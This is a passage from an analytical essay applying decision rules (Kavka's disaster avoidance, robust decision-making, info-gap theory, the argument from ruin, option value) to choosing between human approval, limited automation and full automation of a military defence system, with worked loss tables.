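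McMahan uses an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the objection that people who never exist lose nothing, whereas people born under Soviet domination would suffer from it. A Soviet takeover of the world would change who had children together and when, so eventually everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, they could not say that the takeover had made them worse off. The reason for sparing them domination must therefore be impersonal, and from an impersonal point of view, the existence of future people matters more than whether they live under domination.

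McMahan also argues that people benefit from being brought into existence. Most of us think it wrong to create someone whose life will be nothing but misery, because it would be bad for that person. McMahan infers, much more controversially, that creating someone with a good life is good for that person, and that this gives us some reason to do it. By itself, this view implies that letting humanity die out would be no worse than failing to settle a second planet, if both denied life to the same number of people. McMahan avoids this by adding that extinction would also end human culture and take away much of the meaning of present lives.

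Another danger is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with very good lives. McMahan suggests avoiding this by treating quality and numbers as separate values, so that below a certain quality of life no increase in numbers can make up for a further decline in quality. He doesn't develop the idea, but he can argue against deterrence without a complete theory of population, because his case depends only on the judgement that a war that might end humanity is much worse than a tyranny that probably would not last for ever.

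When he wrote the essay in the spring of 1983, most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. He says in a later note that research on nuclear winter had made extinction look considerably more likely and so strengthened the argument.

Future generations may have reason to object to nuclear deterrence even if war is very unlikely in any one year. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, points out that at 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war passes 50% after 69 years. Deterrence protects each generation until it fails, and then the generation alive at the time and those that follow suffer the consequences. Rendall doubts that countries could reliably disarm completely, because they might rush to rearm in a crisis, and recommends that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to about 200 warheads each.

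The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* replies that we owe future people roughly the same chance of survival as we have, which doesn't require removing every risk. This is a reasonable minimum, but it is unclear whether deterrence meets it. If the chance of war stays the same every year, people born three centuries from now have a much smaller chance of inheriting an undamaged world than we did.

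### The rules in the loss table

Suppose the defender must choose between human approval and full automation, and counts any loss of 100 or more as a disaster. The annual chance of disaster is 20% with human approval and 0.1% with full automation. The defender would choose full automation under either Kavka's principle or expected loss.

If the yearly probability of a malfunction doubles to 0.2%, human approval has the lower expected loss, but disaster avoidance still favours full automation because 0.2% is less than the 20% probability of an attack. This would remain true until malfunctions were as common as attacks, when full automation would lose about 2,000 units in an average year, a hundred times as much as human approval.

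Kavka would not have followed his principle that far. McMahan quotes him as conceding that when nuclear war is likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster is "a rather forlorn hope" and matters less than keeping the disaster small. But this exception applies only when the worse disaster is likely, so it does not cover a malfunction with a probability of 0.2%, even though that probability is high enough to reverse the ranking by expected loss.

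McMahan's rule does not settle the choice between full automation and human approval. Switching to human approval cuts the chance of the worse disaster by 0.1 percentage points but raises the chance of the lesser one by 20 points. The rise is 200 times the reduction, so the switch does not meet his condition. The rule does not support full automation either, because that would make the worse disaster more likely. At a malfunction probability of 0.2%, the rise is still 100 times the reduction, so the rule still does not settle the choice.

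McMahan could relax the condition, since he says we should accept a larger rise when the worse outcome is much worse. If losing 10,000 units is a hundred times as bad as losing 100, perhaps a rise of 100 percentage points in the probability of the smaller loss is acceptable for each point cut from the probability of the larger one. The defender would then choose human approval at 0.2% but not at 0.1%, as it would if it minimised expected loss. Once someone specifies how large an increase counts as "significantly greater", the rule comes close to an expected-loss calculation.

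Limited automation makes Kavka's principle harder to apply, because the defender has to decide whether losses of 40 and 60 count as disasters. The next table gives the yearly probability of a disaster for different cut-offs, assuming a malfunction probability of 0.1%.

| Smallest loss that counts as a disaster | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation | Best under disaster avoidance |
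|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20.1% | 20.1% | Human approval |
| 40 | 20% | 20.1% | 0.1% | Full automation |
| 50 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Tie between limited and full automation |
| 100 | 20% | 0% | 0.1% | Limited automation |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | Tie between human approval and limited automation |

The principle can favour any of the three options, depending on the cut-off. In Kavka's original problem, this hardly matters if everyone agrees that nuclear war and domination are disasters and that ordinary life is not. Losses in defence vary more continuously, and there is no obvious reason to set the cut-off at 50 rather than 40. Contractors and commanders could easily choose a cut-off that favours the option they already prefer.

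### One disaster a hundred times as large

Disaster avoidance is most plausible when the disasters are about equally bad. If they were exactly equal, minimising the chance of a disaster would be the same as minimising the expected loss from disasters. The more they differ in severity, the more the two rules diverge. The next table shows how common malfunctions can be before each rule favours human approval over full automation, assuming a 20% chance of attack each year and a loss of 100 per attack.

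| Loss from a malfunction | Expected loss favours full automation if malfunctions are below | Disaster avoidance favours full automation if malfunctions are below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 16.7% | 20% |
| 1,500 | 1.1% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.16% | 20% |

When a malfunction does the same damage as an attack, the rules nearly agree. At Lackey's ratio of fifteen to one, they disagree if malfunctions happen more often than about once in 90 years. At a hundred to one, they disagree at nearly every malfunction rate that a defender might consider realistic for a new system.

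An example that Lackey used for another purpose illustrates the difference. A dictator offers a group of 100 people a choice between two lotteries. In one, the dictator draws a name and executes that person. In the other, the dictator draws a number from 0 to 99 and executes everyone if it is 54. Each person has a 1% chance of dying either way, so Lackey sees little reason to prefer one lottery to the other.

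Now suppose the second lottery has only 50 numbers, so everyone has a 2% chance of dying. If a single execution counts as a disaster, the first lottery is certain to cause one, while the second has only a 2% chance of doing so. Under disaster avoidance, the group would therefore choose the second, although it doubles each person's risk of death. Kavka could fairly object that his principle doesn't apply, because the group knows the probabilities and the number of deaths.

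The same objection limits what the principle can do for an automated defence. Saying that a malfunction is a hundred times as bad as an attack already puts a figure on the losses. A defender who trusts that figure, and knows how often attacks come, can work out that automation is worthwhile only if attacks are about 120 times as common as malfunctions. It then makes more sense to ask whether attacks are that common than to ask only which is more common. If the defender doesn't trust the figure, the uncertainty is closer to the kind Kavka described, but the true ratio might be ten or ten thousand, and the ranking of the losses would be the same in either case.

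Broome (2013) explains in *A small chance of disaster* that, under expected utility theory, a small chance of disaster is sometimes the most important consideration in a decision, depending on how bad the disaster would be. Broome writes about climate change, but the same reasoning applies to a defender, for whom the size of the worst malfunction matters more than Kavka's principle allows. If malfunction losses have a fat tail, even a ratio of a hundred to one may be an underestimate.

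Some defenders may not be able to rank the probabilities either. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* notes that under severe uncertainty, people may be unable or unwilling to say which of two outcomes is more likely. In the original loss table, the ranking is easy because attacks are much more common than malfunctions. But if the defender counts only losses in the thousands as disasters and allows for an overwhelming attack, they have to compare two events that may each happen less than once in a thousand years.

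### How far automated defence resembles deterrence

In both cases the worse disaster may start with a false alarm and may be unprecedented, so nobody can estimate its probability from past failures. The main similarity, though, is that both have a middle option. Kavka and McMahan both came to think that a small arsenal was better than the existing ones, and McMahan suggested that it might be better in some respects and worse in none. Limited automation has nearly the same appeal, but it stops less of the damage from a fast attack than full automation does, so it does not dominate full automation.

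The lesser disasters, domination and losses from attacks, are much less alike. Domination had never happened to the United States, so a government considering disarmament could only guess at its likelihood. But a defender can count fast attacks and measure the resulting losses. Kavka's two-dimensional uncertainty therefore applies only to the malfunction half of the defender's problem. A defender who follows disaster avoidance ignores the good evidence about attacks along with the poor evidence about malfunctions.

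Attacks also recur, and over fifty years a defender who requires human approval can expect about ten, with a total loss of 1,000 units. If attacks came every year, the total would be 5,000. The chance of at least one attack over that period is practically 100% in both cases, so a defender who looks only at that chance cannot tell a tolerable policy from a ruinous one. This is less of a problem for the nuclear argument, because a country that has lost a nuclear war or fallen under a rival's control is unlikely to face the same choice again soon.

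The risk of a malfunction also accumulates, though more slowly. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one malfunction passes 50% after about 700 years. If a government runs many independent systems, a disaster becomes likely much sooner, and under Kavka's exception the government should then consider how large the disaster would be.

A nuclear deterrent works by persuading a rival not to attack, while an automated defence can physically stop an attack that has already begun. Kavka wanted deterrence to work against reckless leaders as well as cautious ones, and in unforeseen circumstances, because a single failure could be catastrophic. That is a strong reason to make a retaliatory threat as credible as possible, even if a weaker threat would deter most rivals, but a much weaker reason to remove the limits on a defensive system. If a defensive system misses one attack in the loss table, the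 defender loses at most 100 units and can repair the system's faults before the next attack, whereas a malfunction in a system without limits causes a loss a hundred times as large.

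## Robust decision-making: options that do acceptably in most futures

Each rule so far starts from a fixed list of options and tells the defender which one to choose. A defender can often do better by finding out when an option fails and then improving it. Around 2000, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for this, called robust decision-making, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts test each option in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. They don't have to agree beforehand on which future is most likely.

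The method grew out of an argument over military models. In April 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their combat-modelling colleagues to predict the coming war. Everyone knew which forces each side had, but the modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models to predict. Robust decision-making gives a partial answer, because a model too unreliable to forecast a war may still show which assumptions a plan depends on.

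### How analysts test a plan

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in southern California used the method to check its long-range plan, which it had written in 2005 without considering climate change.

1. **Frame the choice.** The agency's managers and the people it served discussed their goals, the actions open to them and the main uncertainties. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, came out at least 20% above the best estimate.
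2. **Run the plan through many futures.** RAND's analysts simulated it in 200 futures with different climates, costs and rates of progress on the agency's own projects. It failed in about 120.
3. **Find the conditions for failure.** A statistical search through the results showed that costs became high when three things happened together. Rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change hit imported water harder than expected.
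4. **Redesign the plan.** If the agency checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and acted when it grew too large, the number of failures fell to about 30.
5. **Show the trade-offs.** With every improvement on the list, nearly all the failures disappeared, but that plan was also the hardest to carry out. The agency chose regular checks and some early investment in recycling and water storage, which left 25 failures.

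The analysts left the forecast until last, so people could first ask which futures would make the plan fail and whether it was worth paying to guard against them. Planners usually settle on the most likely future and then look for the best plan for it, which lets anyone who dislikes the plan attack the forecast. According to Lempert and colleagues, who helped invent the method and so are not neutral judges of it, even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the result. This is plausible, since a sceptic might accept a cheap precaution more readily than a prediction.

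### A stress test of the loss table

Suppose the defender decides that an expected loss of more than 25 units a year is unacceptable. Each future combines a yearly probability of a fast attack, between 0.05 and 0.4, with a yearly probability of the malfunction condition, between 0.0001 and 0.01. The analyst spreads the futures evenly over both ranges and calculates each option's expected loss in each future.

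Limited automation passes in every future because its expected loss never exceeds 17.2. Human approval passes in 57% of the futures and full automation in 20%.

In this case, human approval fails when attacks come more often than once in four years. Full automation fails when the yearly probability of the malfunction condition is above about 0.002, or once in 500 years, almost regardless of how often attacks come.

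Human approval would be acceptable in every future if people could approve responses fast enough to limit the loss from an attack to 62 units instead of 100. Full automation would be too if a malfunction could never cause a loss of more than about 1,980 units.

Suppose engineers use the second idea to design a looser form of limited automation. The system may take any measure that could do at most 1,900 units of damage by mistake, and it still holds the loss from an attack to 10. At the baseline probabilities its expected loss is 5.5, against 8.9 for the original limited automation. In the worst future the looser design's expected loss is 24.2, against 17.2 for the original. Both designs are acceptable throughout the range, so the defender can choose between a lower loss in likely conditions and a lower loss in bad ones. This is a much easier choice than between human approval and full automation.

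### How the method differs from maximin and info-gap theory

A worst-case rule like maximin, applied to the same range of probabilities, ranks human approval above full automation only because full automation's worst case is worse.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that rules of this kind give too much weight to the most extreme probabilities. They imagine two tax policies that do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if markets fail completely, but one does better in between. Someone who considers only the extremes would have no reason to prefer either policy, and might prefer the less robust one if it did slightly better at one end.

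Counting the futures in which an option passes avoids this problem, but missing the limit by one unit then counts the same as missing it by a thousand. Maximin at least accounts for how bad the worst case is.

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory also looks for acceptable results rather than the best ones, but it begins with a best estimate. The analyst asks how wrong the estimate could be before the option became unacceptable:

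An option's robustness is the largest fraction α for which the option stays within the limit as long as no estimate is off by more than α.

With baseline probabilities of 0.2 and 0.001 and a limit of 25 on expected loss, human approval reaches this limit when the error in the probabilities is 25%. Full automation reaches it at 98% and limited automation at 205%. By this measure, full automation is more robust than human approval.

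The main weakness, as Sprenger points out drawing on work by the critic Moshe Sniedovich, is that the analyst tests the options only near the first estimate, which is of little use if that estimate is grossly wrong. In the example, the test of full automation stops at a malfunction probability of about 0.002, a fifth of the way to the top of the range. If the first estimate had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, full automation could have tolerated an error of only 6.5%, and human approval would have done better. The simple version used here also allows the same percentage error in both probabilities, although the defender knows much more about attacks than about malfunctions.

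Info-gap theory can still improve on a plain best guess. Sprenger describes how scientists recommended captive breeding to save the Sumatran rhino because it had the highest expected utility. Policymakers followed the advice, with disastrous consequences. Other researchers later reanalysed the problem with info-gap theory and found that captive breeding was the best option only if the estimates were nearly right. When they allowed for larger errors, a new reserve did better. But they already knew the outcome, and it's harder to decide in advance how much error to allow for.

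The choice between the two methods may not matter much in practice. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied both to the problem of cutting greenhouse gases when the climate may have an unknown threshold, and reached similar but not identical recommendations.

### A lake with an unknown tipping point

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared several decision rules on a simulated lake. A town beside the lake gains from development that adds phosphorus to the water. Above some unknown level of phosphorus, the lake turns cloudy, perhaps permanently.

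An engineering course's version of the model, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), sets out how it works. Next year's phosphorus is the sum of:

- 0.2 × this year's phosphorus
- a natural inflow of about 0.1
- the town's pollution
- a further 0.25 if the lake is past its threshold.

The last term stands for phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles. Without pollution, a clear lake settles at 0.125, while a lake that stays cloudy settles at about 0.44. If the threshold is below about 0.44, the lake will normally stay cloudy even after the town stops polluting. The town gains 1 unit of value for each unit of pollution and loses 10 every year the lake is cloudy.

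The town chooses how much pollution to allow at first, how fast it may grow and how wide a safety margin to keep. In the course's version, evidence from nearby lakes suggests the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely about 0.8. If the town fully trusts this evidence, its best strategy starts with pollution of 0.31. But if the threshold is really 0.3, the phosphorus rises from 0.125 to about 0.44 in the first year and the lake turns cloudy at once.

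Lempert and Collins compared expected utility and the precautionary principle with three definitions of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing well enough over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. They also thought robust methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings.

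The course exercise shows why the optimal strategy is fragile. It compares that strategy with a cautious one that starts with almost no pollution.

| True threshold | Value of the optimal strategy | Value of the cautious strategy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

If the lake is hardy, the town loses about 8 by being cautious. If it is fragile, the town loses about 293 by trusting the evidence. The optimal strategy is therefore worth choosing only if the odds of the good case are better than about 37 to 1. (The exercise does not fully reproduce the original study, and its author had to guess the cautious strategy's settings from a graph, so the figures are only illustrative.)

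A supporter of expected utility could fairly say that the town's mistake was to trust the evidence completely. If the town had given the fragile lake even a 3% chance, maximising expected utility would have led to the same cautious choice. The formula for trading performance against sensitivity is also close to Ellsberg's proposal for ambiguous probabilities, since it takes a weighted average of regret under the best estimate and regret under the worst distribution. The lake example is therefore good evidence against relying on one estimate, but weaker evidence against expected utility.

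*Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* reports a similar result for another simulated lake, where the strategy with the highest expected utility deteriorated severely.

The condition about a rich set of options also applies to automated defence. Without the option of limited automation, neither of the other options would pass in every future, and the analyst could only report which failed more often.

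### Hidden probabilities

The share of futures in which an option passes depends on how the analyst samples them. Full automation passed in only 20% of the futures because the analyst spread the malfunction probabilities evenly between 0.0001 and 0.01, which puts about 91% of those probabilities above the baseline of 0.001.

The analyst could just as well have spread the futures evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.0001 to 0.001 contains as many futures as the range from 0.001 to 0.01. This is a natural choice when people know a quantity only to within about a factor of ten. Or the analyst could have spread the futures evenly over the number of years between malfunctions, from 100 to 10,000.

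| How the analyst spreads the malfunction futures | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evenly by probability | 57% | 100% | 20% |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale | 57% | 100% | 66% |
| Evenly by years between malfunctions | 57% | 100% | 96% |

Full automation goes from well behind human approval to well ahead of it, even though every row uses the same losses, options and range. The result for human approval stays the same because its expected loss doesn't depend on malfunctions.

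Mogensen and Thorstad raise this kind of problem as a challenge to the whole method. The method's supporters say the evidence is too poor to justify a single set of probabilities. But to claim that an option does acceptably in most futures, they need a way to measure "most", and that measure behaves very much like a probability. Three operational researchers noticed in 1972 that counting acceptable outcomes is equivalent to assuming all outcomes are equally likely and valuing each at 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not.

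Leonard Savage's objection to probabilities of probabilities makes the problem worse, because they average out to a single probability even when the analyst has said that no single probability is justified. The average also depends on the scale used. It is about 0.005 if the analyst treats every malfunction probability in the range as equally likely, about 0.002 if the analyst spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the probability, and about 0.0005 if the analyst spreads it evenly over the expected number of years between malfunctions.

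Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. When evidence is vague, perhaps no exact probability is correct, and the right response is to hold the whole range. If so, measuring how much of the range makes an option acceptable would not mean assigning any probability in it a chance of being the correct one.

Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this will persuade. Writers on robust decision-making often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. Most applications also count possible states of the world rather than sets of probabilities, and exactly one state must be true. Mogensen and Thorstad think this makes it harder to answer the objection that the method relies on hidden probabilities.

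The reply has a further weakness for a defender, because someone still has to choose the measure even if it is not a probability, and the table shows that this choice can decide which option wins. A contractor would presumably prefer to count in years.

A better defence of the method is to rely less on the counts. Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 that robust decision-making "does not determine the best strategy", and analysts can report the conditions under which a policy fails without saying how much of the range those conditions cover. A study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, Mogensen and Thorstad's main example, did something like this. Its analysts ran the policies through 1,611 futures and mapped which did better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of certain market failures, so readers could look up the result for their own beliefs. A combination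 of taxes and subsidies did better than taxes alone if both probabilities were moderate or large.

In such a report on the loss table, the defender would read that full automation is acceptable only if malfunctions happen less than about once in 500 years, and human approval only if attacks happen no more than once in four years. Limited automation is acceptable in every future considered. None of these findings depends on the scale.

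### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad also consider the challenge of explaining why anyone should look for an acceptable option instead of the best one. Robustness alone doesn't require settling for an acceptable option, because a robust choice can also be the option that is best under the largest share of the possible probability assignments, as Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s.

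The economist Herbert Simon gave the usual argument for "satisficing". Searching takes effort, so a sensible person looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough. But in robust decision-making the analyst has already found the options and compares them side by side, so stopping early saves no effort. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that people may sometimes take less than the best even when the best requires no extra effort or sacrifice. This could allow a defender to choose a dominated option. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid that by treating an acceptable result as necessary but not sufficient for choosing an option, so the defender can still discard dominated options.

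Their own argument comes from voting theory and treats each set of probabilities in the range as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter chooses the option that is best given its probabilities, as in an ordinary election. If the defender looks for acceptable results instead, each voter chooses every option that meets the standard, as in approval voting.

Like an ordinary election, Starr's rule can go wrong when similar options split the vote. In the loss table, on the logarithmic scale, limited automation has the lowest expected loss in about 65% of the futures and full automation in the other 35%, so limited automation wins. But if two contractors offer almost identical versions of limited automation, and each is best in half of that 65%, full automation wins with 35% against less than 33% for each rival. Approval voting avoids this problem because both versions pass in every future, while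 full automation still passes in 66%.

This works only if the standard is fixed. Researchers who use the method often define an acceptable result as one with low regret, so adding a new option can make a previously acceptable one unacceptable, just as it can reverse a choice under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute limit. They add that a catastrophe nothing could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though its regret would be zero. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had defended regret by arguing that decision-makers do not want to look foolish in hindsight. For a defender trying to avoid disaster, the absolute limit seems clearly better.

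The limit still affects the results. The next table shows the share of futures in which each option passes, with the malfunction probabilities on the logarithmic scale.

| Highest acceptable expected loss | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 14% | 51% | 39% |
| 15 | 29% | 87% | 52% |
| 25 | 57% | 100% | 66% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Limited automation ranks first or joint first in every row. Human approval ranks last until the limit reaches 40. At that point it passes in every future, and full automation ranks last.

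Even with a limit of 25, counting passes makes full automation look better than it is. Its expected loss averages about 25.3 over the futures on the logarithmic scale, compared with 22.5 for human approval. It passes more often but fails by much more, with expected losses of up to 105. Counting passes ignores the size of the failures, which is a serious fault in a rule for choosing between frequent small losses and a rare enormous one. A defender could reduce the problem by adding a second, higher limit that an option must never exceed, but the rule would then depend partly on the worst case, as maximin does.

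Mogensen and Thorstad tentatively conclude that approval voting gives a good reason to prefer acceptable results to Starr's rule, but they admit that other voting systems might be better and need no standard of acceptability. They also point out that nobody can yet judge the method by its long-run results, because it is too new and the policies take decades to play out.

### Security and defence planning

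RAND has used the method where the chance of an attack was one of the main unknowns. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a programme under which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Lempert and colleagues describe how analysts varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs to see when the programme would save taxpayers money. The two factors that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners.

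The programme saved money over a very wide range of assumptions. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded the opposite because they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. Almost any other assumption would have changed their answer. Congress renewed the programme. The analysts were useful because they found that the dispute depended on a political guess that both agencies had treated as settled. A better forecast of terrorism would not have revealed this.

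The evidence is thinner in military planning. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied robust decision-making to the mix of munitions that aircraft deliver. They presented the work as a proof of concept and concluded that the method could help planners prepare for a wide range of hard-to-predict futures. The method is promising, but a demonstration can't show that forces planned this way fare better in war.

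Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) used info-gap theory to study how a government should divide its defence budget when the likelihood of war is extremely uncertain. They found that aiming for a robustly acceptable result is usually preferable to maximising expected utility. A government that wants robustness also spends more on some kinds of defence and less on others, so it can't just add a safety margin to every part of the budget.

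*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes the aim of robust decision-making as better decisions rather than better predictions. To use it for an automated defence, analysts would need a model that includes the ways the system might fail, but they can test only the failures that somebody has thought of. They can reduce this problem by asking critics to propose new futures and by searching by computer for cases that would overturn the conclusion.

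For limited automation, the most important future to add is one in which the limits fail. Suppose a faulty system sometimes gets past its restrictions and does 10,000 units of damage instead of 60. If the highest acceptable expected loss is 25 units, limited automation still passes in every future as long as this happens in fewer than about 8% of malfunctions. Engineers could estimate that share on a test range.

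## Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

If the limits on an automated system fail, the defender will want to stop using it. The loss table is built on the assumption that this is possible, since each year is a new choice between the same three options. In practice, a decision to automate or to wait may be hard to reverse.

### Losses, policies and leads

Deaths such as those on the Stark and on Flight 655 cannot be undone. Some policies are also irreversible. A navy that retires the crews who used to watch its radar screens may be unable to go back to human approval, even if the machines that replaced them have never made a mistake. Advocates of automation usually have a third kind of irreversible loss in mind, a lead that cannot be regained. The Harvard students who defended the Pentagon's strategy, for example, called falling behind technologically the most dangerous risk of all.

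A decision can be reversible even when the harm it causes is not. A captain can switch an automatic gun back to manual in a moment but cannot bring back the passengers of an airliner it has shot down. The OECD points out that spending on protection can also be irreversible, because specialised equipment such as a fishing fleet has little value for anything else.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. He therefore distinguishes between harms that remove a later choice and harms that are different in kind from anything people might accept in exchange. Economists can price a lost choice, but that price does not include whatever makes a death different from a sum of money.

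Rivals often catch up, so a claim that a lead will be lost for good needs evidence. The American monopoly on atomic bombs, for example, lasted only four years. But a lead may sometimes be lost for good, and a defender can count that loss among the disadvantages of waiting.

### How a small yearly risk accumulates

If a failure has probability p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the baseline of p = 0.001, the chance is 3% in 30 years and 9.5% in 100. A government that runs ten independent systems of this kind has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

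Joseph Nye argues in The Strategist that one year's events change the next year's odds of nuclear war, so the years can't be treated like a series of coin flips. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides in 1962. Nye therefore rejects predictions like that of the novelist and scientist C.P. Snow, who in 1960 called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". He also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of war is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total for all time is only about 5%.

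If the annual probability of a malfunction starts at 0.001 and falls by a fifth every year, the total probability over all time is about 0.5%. If it falls by 2% a year, the total is about 5%. The long-run danger therefore depends more on how quickly engineers remove faults than on the starting probability. But engineers also add functions and replace components, which can introduce new faults, and they cannot correct the cause of a failure that nobody has yet seen. A defender would therefore need evidence of a steady decline before relying on one.

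### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that ruin, one kind of irreversible loss, calls for a different way of deciding. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can't keep playing. Anyone who keeps taking a small, constant risk of ruin will eventually be ruined.

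The average result is a poor guide for one person who has to keep taking a risk that could ruin them. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each round, with a 90% chance of gaining 50% and a 10% chance of losing it all. The average result of one round is a gain of 35%. After 50 rounds, the average holding across many such gamblers is more than three million times the original stake, but 99.5% of them have nothing. The average comes entirely from the few who never lost a round.

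Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable, and change or abandon whatever creates it. They apply this only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants, but would allow small amounts of nuclear power because an accident would do only local damage. By this standard, an air-defence battery that shoots down an airliner causes a terrible loss but not ruin. A system that could start a nuclear war might well risk ruin, and so might a single program that guards every network in a country.

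The advice to treat ruin as inevitable, however, ignores how long it is likely to take. Ruin takes a thousand years on average at a yearly probability of 0.001, and a million years at one in a million. Both are inevitable if nothing ever changes, but a country would be foolish to treat them as equally urgent.

A more serious difficulty for the argument from ruin is that attackers can ruin a country too. In the table with four states, human approval and full automation each have a worst loss of 10,000, the first from an overwhelming attack and the second from a malfunction. If a loss of 10,000 is ruin, and the yearly probability is 0.0005 for the attack and 0.001 for the malfunction, the chance of ruin within a century is 4.9% under human approval and 9.5% under full automation. If the two probabilities are swapped, full automation is safer. Under the argument from ruin, the defender should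 compare these chances instead of the average losses, but the argument favours neither option until someone has estimated them.

Taleb and colleagues have a partial answer. They distrust adding something new to ward off a threat, because the addition is likely to create its own risks. They prefer to remove whatever feeds the threat, or to put up barriers that stop harm from spreading. This counts against full automation, which adds one possible catastrophe to prevent another. But in the same paper they remark that nobody gives up an army because there was no war the other day. An army is also an added defence that can cause disasters, so they must accept that some additions are worth their risks.

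The argument is more useful when a third option avoids both kinds of ruin. With limited automation, the defender loses at most 6,000 units in that table. If the defender can recover from such a loss, limited automation is the only option with no chance of ruin, and the defender can choose it without knowing which catastrophe is more likely.

### What a year's delay is worth

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the possible losses are moderate rather than ruinous, if the defender will learn something in the meantime. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out this benefit of waiting.

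Their problem was whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but an owner who develops it can't go back. The usual method is to estimate the average future benefit of each choice and pick the higher. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having used it, along with generations of other analysts. The method ignores the fact that an owner who has kept the choice open will know more next year and can choose accordingly. The extra benefit of choosing after the facts are known is the option value:

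Option value = average of (the better choice in each case) − the better of (the average for each choice).

It can never be negative, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose a defender must choose between human approval and full automation, and a year of tests will show whether the yearly malfunction probability is 0.0001 or 0.0019, which are equally likely. Full automation has an expected loss of 4.6 units a year at the lower probability and 22.6 at the higher, for an average of 13.6. Human approval has an expected loss of 20 at either probability. After the tests, the defender would automate if the probability is the lower one and keep human approval if it is the higher, for an average expected loss of 12.3 units a year.

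| Plan | Expected loss over ten years |
|---|---:|
| Human approval throughout | 200 |
| Permanent full automation now | 136 |
| Human approval for a year, then the better option | 131 |
| Full automation now, withdrawn if the tests go badly | 124 |

If full automation is permanent, the defender should wait. Waiting adds 6.4 units of loss in the first year, because losses are 20 under human approval and 13.6 under full automation. It then saves an average of 1.3 units a year for nine years, and this total of about 11.7 is the option value. The savings take about six years to make up for the added loss, so a defender with a shorter horizon should automate at once.

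If the defender can withdraw the system, there is no reason to wait, because automating now gives better protection in the meantime and leaves the same choice open next year. As Fisher explains, postponing a decision has value only if the person will learn something, and learning has value only if the person can still act on it. In this example, keeping the old crews in training so that the navy could go back to using them would be worth up to about 6 units over the ten years.

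Waiting saves only about 5 units overall, so a 1% chance that the delay gives a rival a permanent lead would cancel the saving if that lead caused a loss of more than about 530 units. This is a legitimate argument for acting quickly, but anyone who makes it needs to estimate both the chance and the size of the loss.

The tests must also be reliable. If they are wrong more than about 14% of the time, they are worthless, because the expected loss after a bad result would still be below 20 and the defender would automate anyway. To justify waiting over ten years, they must be right at least 94% of the time.

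### Learning in the laboratory and learning in use

The example assumes that engineers can discover the malfunction rate without putting the system into service. If the rate could be discovered only through real use, the defender would learn nothing about it from a year of human approval. Waiting a year and then automating would lead to losses of 142 units over ten years, more than automating immediately.

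Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree largely about whether society learns about the risks by waiting or by using the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society learns about the risks as time passes, and the best path is gradual adoption. If the damage is proportional to the gain in productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only when people use a system, so a regulator may have to allow more use to learn about them.

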